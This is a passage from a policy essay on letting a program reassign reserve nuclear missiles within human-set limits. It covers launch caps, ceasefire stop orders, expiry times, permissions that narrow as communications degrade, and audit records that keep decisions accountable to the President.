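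A substitution table can help staff avoid sending a missile over another country, because they can plot the path for each of its 20 entries. They would see that Missile 21 crosses Norland on its way to Kestrel and could list Missile 22 instead. If staff set limits on the algorithm rather than listing substitutions, someone has to think of the problem before seeing a path that crosses another country.

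Suppose the President orders a limited strike and wants the enemy to see that it involves only twenty missiles. Planners hold ten more in reserve to deter a third country. One missile in ten fails to launch, and one in five reports of a successful launch is lost. On average, 18 missiles launch and two fail, but headquarters receives no launch report for five or six. If a program used a reserve missile to replace each of those five or six, an average of 23 missiles would launch. The enemy might mistake the later launches for a second wave, and only four or five missiles would remain in reserve.

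A cap of twenty launches would prevent this, but only if the program counted every silent missile as launched. The program could then replace a missile only after confirming that the missile had failed. The cap would leave a few targets unstruck, but a president who wanted to show restraint might well accept that.

Suppose twelve missiles have launched when the enemy offers a ceasefire and the President accepts. Nobody can recall the twelve, but the program may also have just told Missile 21's crew to launch, and the order to stop may take a slower route. If the messages are numbered, the crew can follow whichever of those it has received was sent last, but it may still launch before the order to stop arrives.

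The crew could instead launch a replacement only after receiving a final confirmation. If the confirmation has an 85 per cent chance of getting through, Missile 21's damage expectancy against Kestrel falls from 0.63 to 0.54. Saltini and colleagues describe the underlying conflict as the "always-never dilemma", in which nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. There is a strong case for accepting the lower damage expectancy, because failing to launch a replacement lets one target survive, while launching it after a ceasefire could restart the war.

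Suppose people approved a strike on the mobile launcher Heron when it was in open country, and it has since parked three kilometres from a town. If they approved the launcher by name, the program can redirect the missile to the launcher's new position, but if they approved a location, the missile hits an empty field. Wasting a missile does much less harm than striking near a town, but a military that wants to hit mobile launchers will prefer to approve them by name. It would then need to set a limit on expected deaths and have the program recalculate the expected deaths for each new location, though this would not replace the legal judgement.

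### Safeguards on reassignment within limits

A government that allowed human-authorised autonomy could write the permission narrowly. For the strike on twenty targets, it might read:

"For 30 minutes after the launch order, the program may assign Missile 21, 22 or 23 to any of the twenty listed targets if a crew has confirmed that the target's original missile cannot launch. The replacement may not fly over Norland or have a higher yield than the original. The expected deaths from the whole attack must stay below the number the President approved. An order to stop cancels this permission. If any condition is in doubt, the target is not struck."

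The fixed list of target coordinates prevents the program from following a launcher into a town, and keeps the arrangement within the limit that Peters sets on target sets. The limits on yield and path cover the most obvious ways a replacement can differ from the original, and a small checking program can enforce them.

The time limit matters because the facts behind the approval go out of date. Winds shift, people flee their homes, and governments start to negotiate. Without an expiry time, the program could launch a reserve missile hours after the approval if a report of a failure arrived late. Thirty minutes is only an example. In choosing a limit, planners would have to weigh the chance that more failures come to light against the chance that the situation has changed.

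The permission could also shrink as information gets worse. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, proposes this approach, with people deciding and recording in advance which decisions a system may never make. The program might use the full limits while all three reporting channels worked, use only the substitution table with one channel left, and make no changes with none. An enemy could then prevent replacements by jamming the channels, but could not cause a wrong launch that way.

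Doing nothing is a better default here than in most military systems, because the original attack continues without the replacement. In the example, an average of two missiles in twenty fail. If crews' confirmations get through four times in five, the program receives them for an average of 1.6 failures, so the default leaves an average of 0.4 targets without a replacement missile. That number would be much higher after an enemy attack that destroyed most of the communications, which is also when headquarters would know least about what it was striking.

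Records would help to establish responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering a mission plan as a legal instrument and recording the approving officer as the person who set its scope. If someone altered the system after its legal review, the next check would detect the change, and the system's permission would narrow or end. The paper's example is a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise. A nuclear version would also have to record the reports the program received, the alternatives it rejected and the rules it applied, and send copies elsewhere in case headquarters was destroyed.

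Shanahan wants national leaders to know what part AI played in the recommendations they receive. Before ordering a plan that may change, the President would also need to know that the program can replace missiles and how many more people might die as a result. If staff had already done the calculations, an adviser could explain this in two sentences, even when the President had only fifteen minutes to decide.
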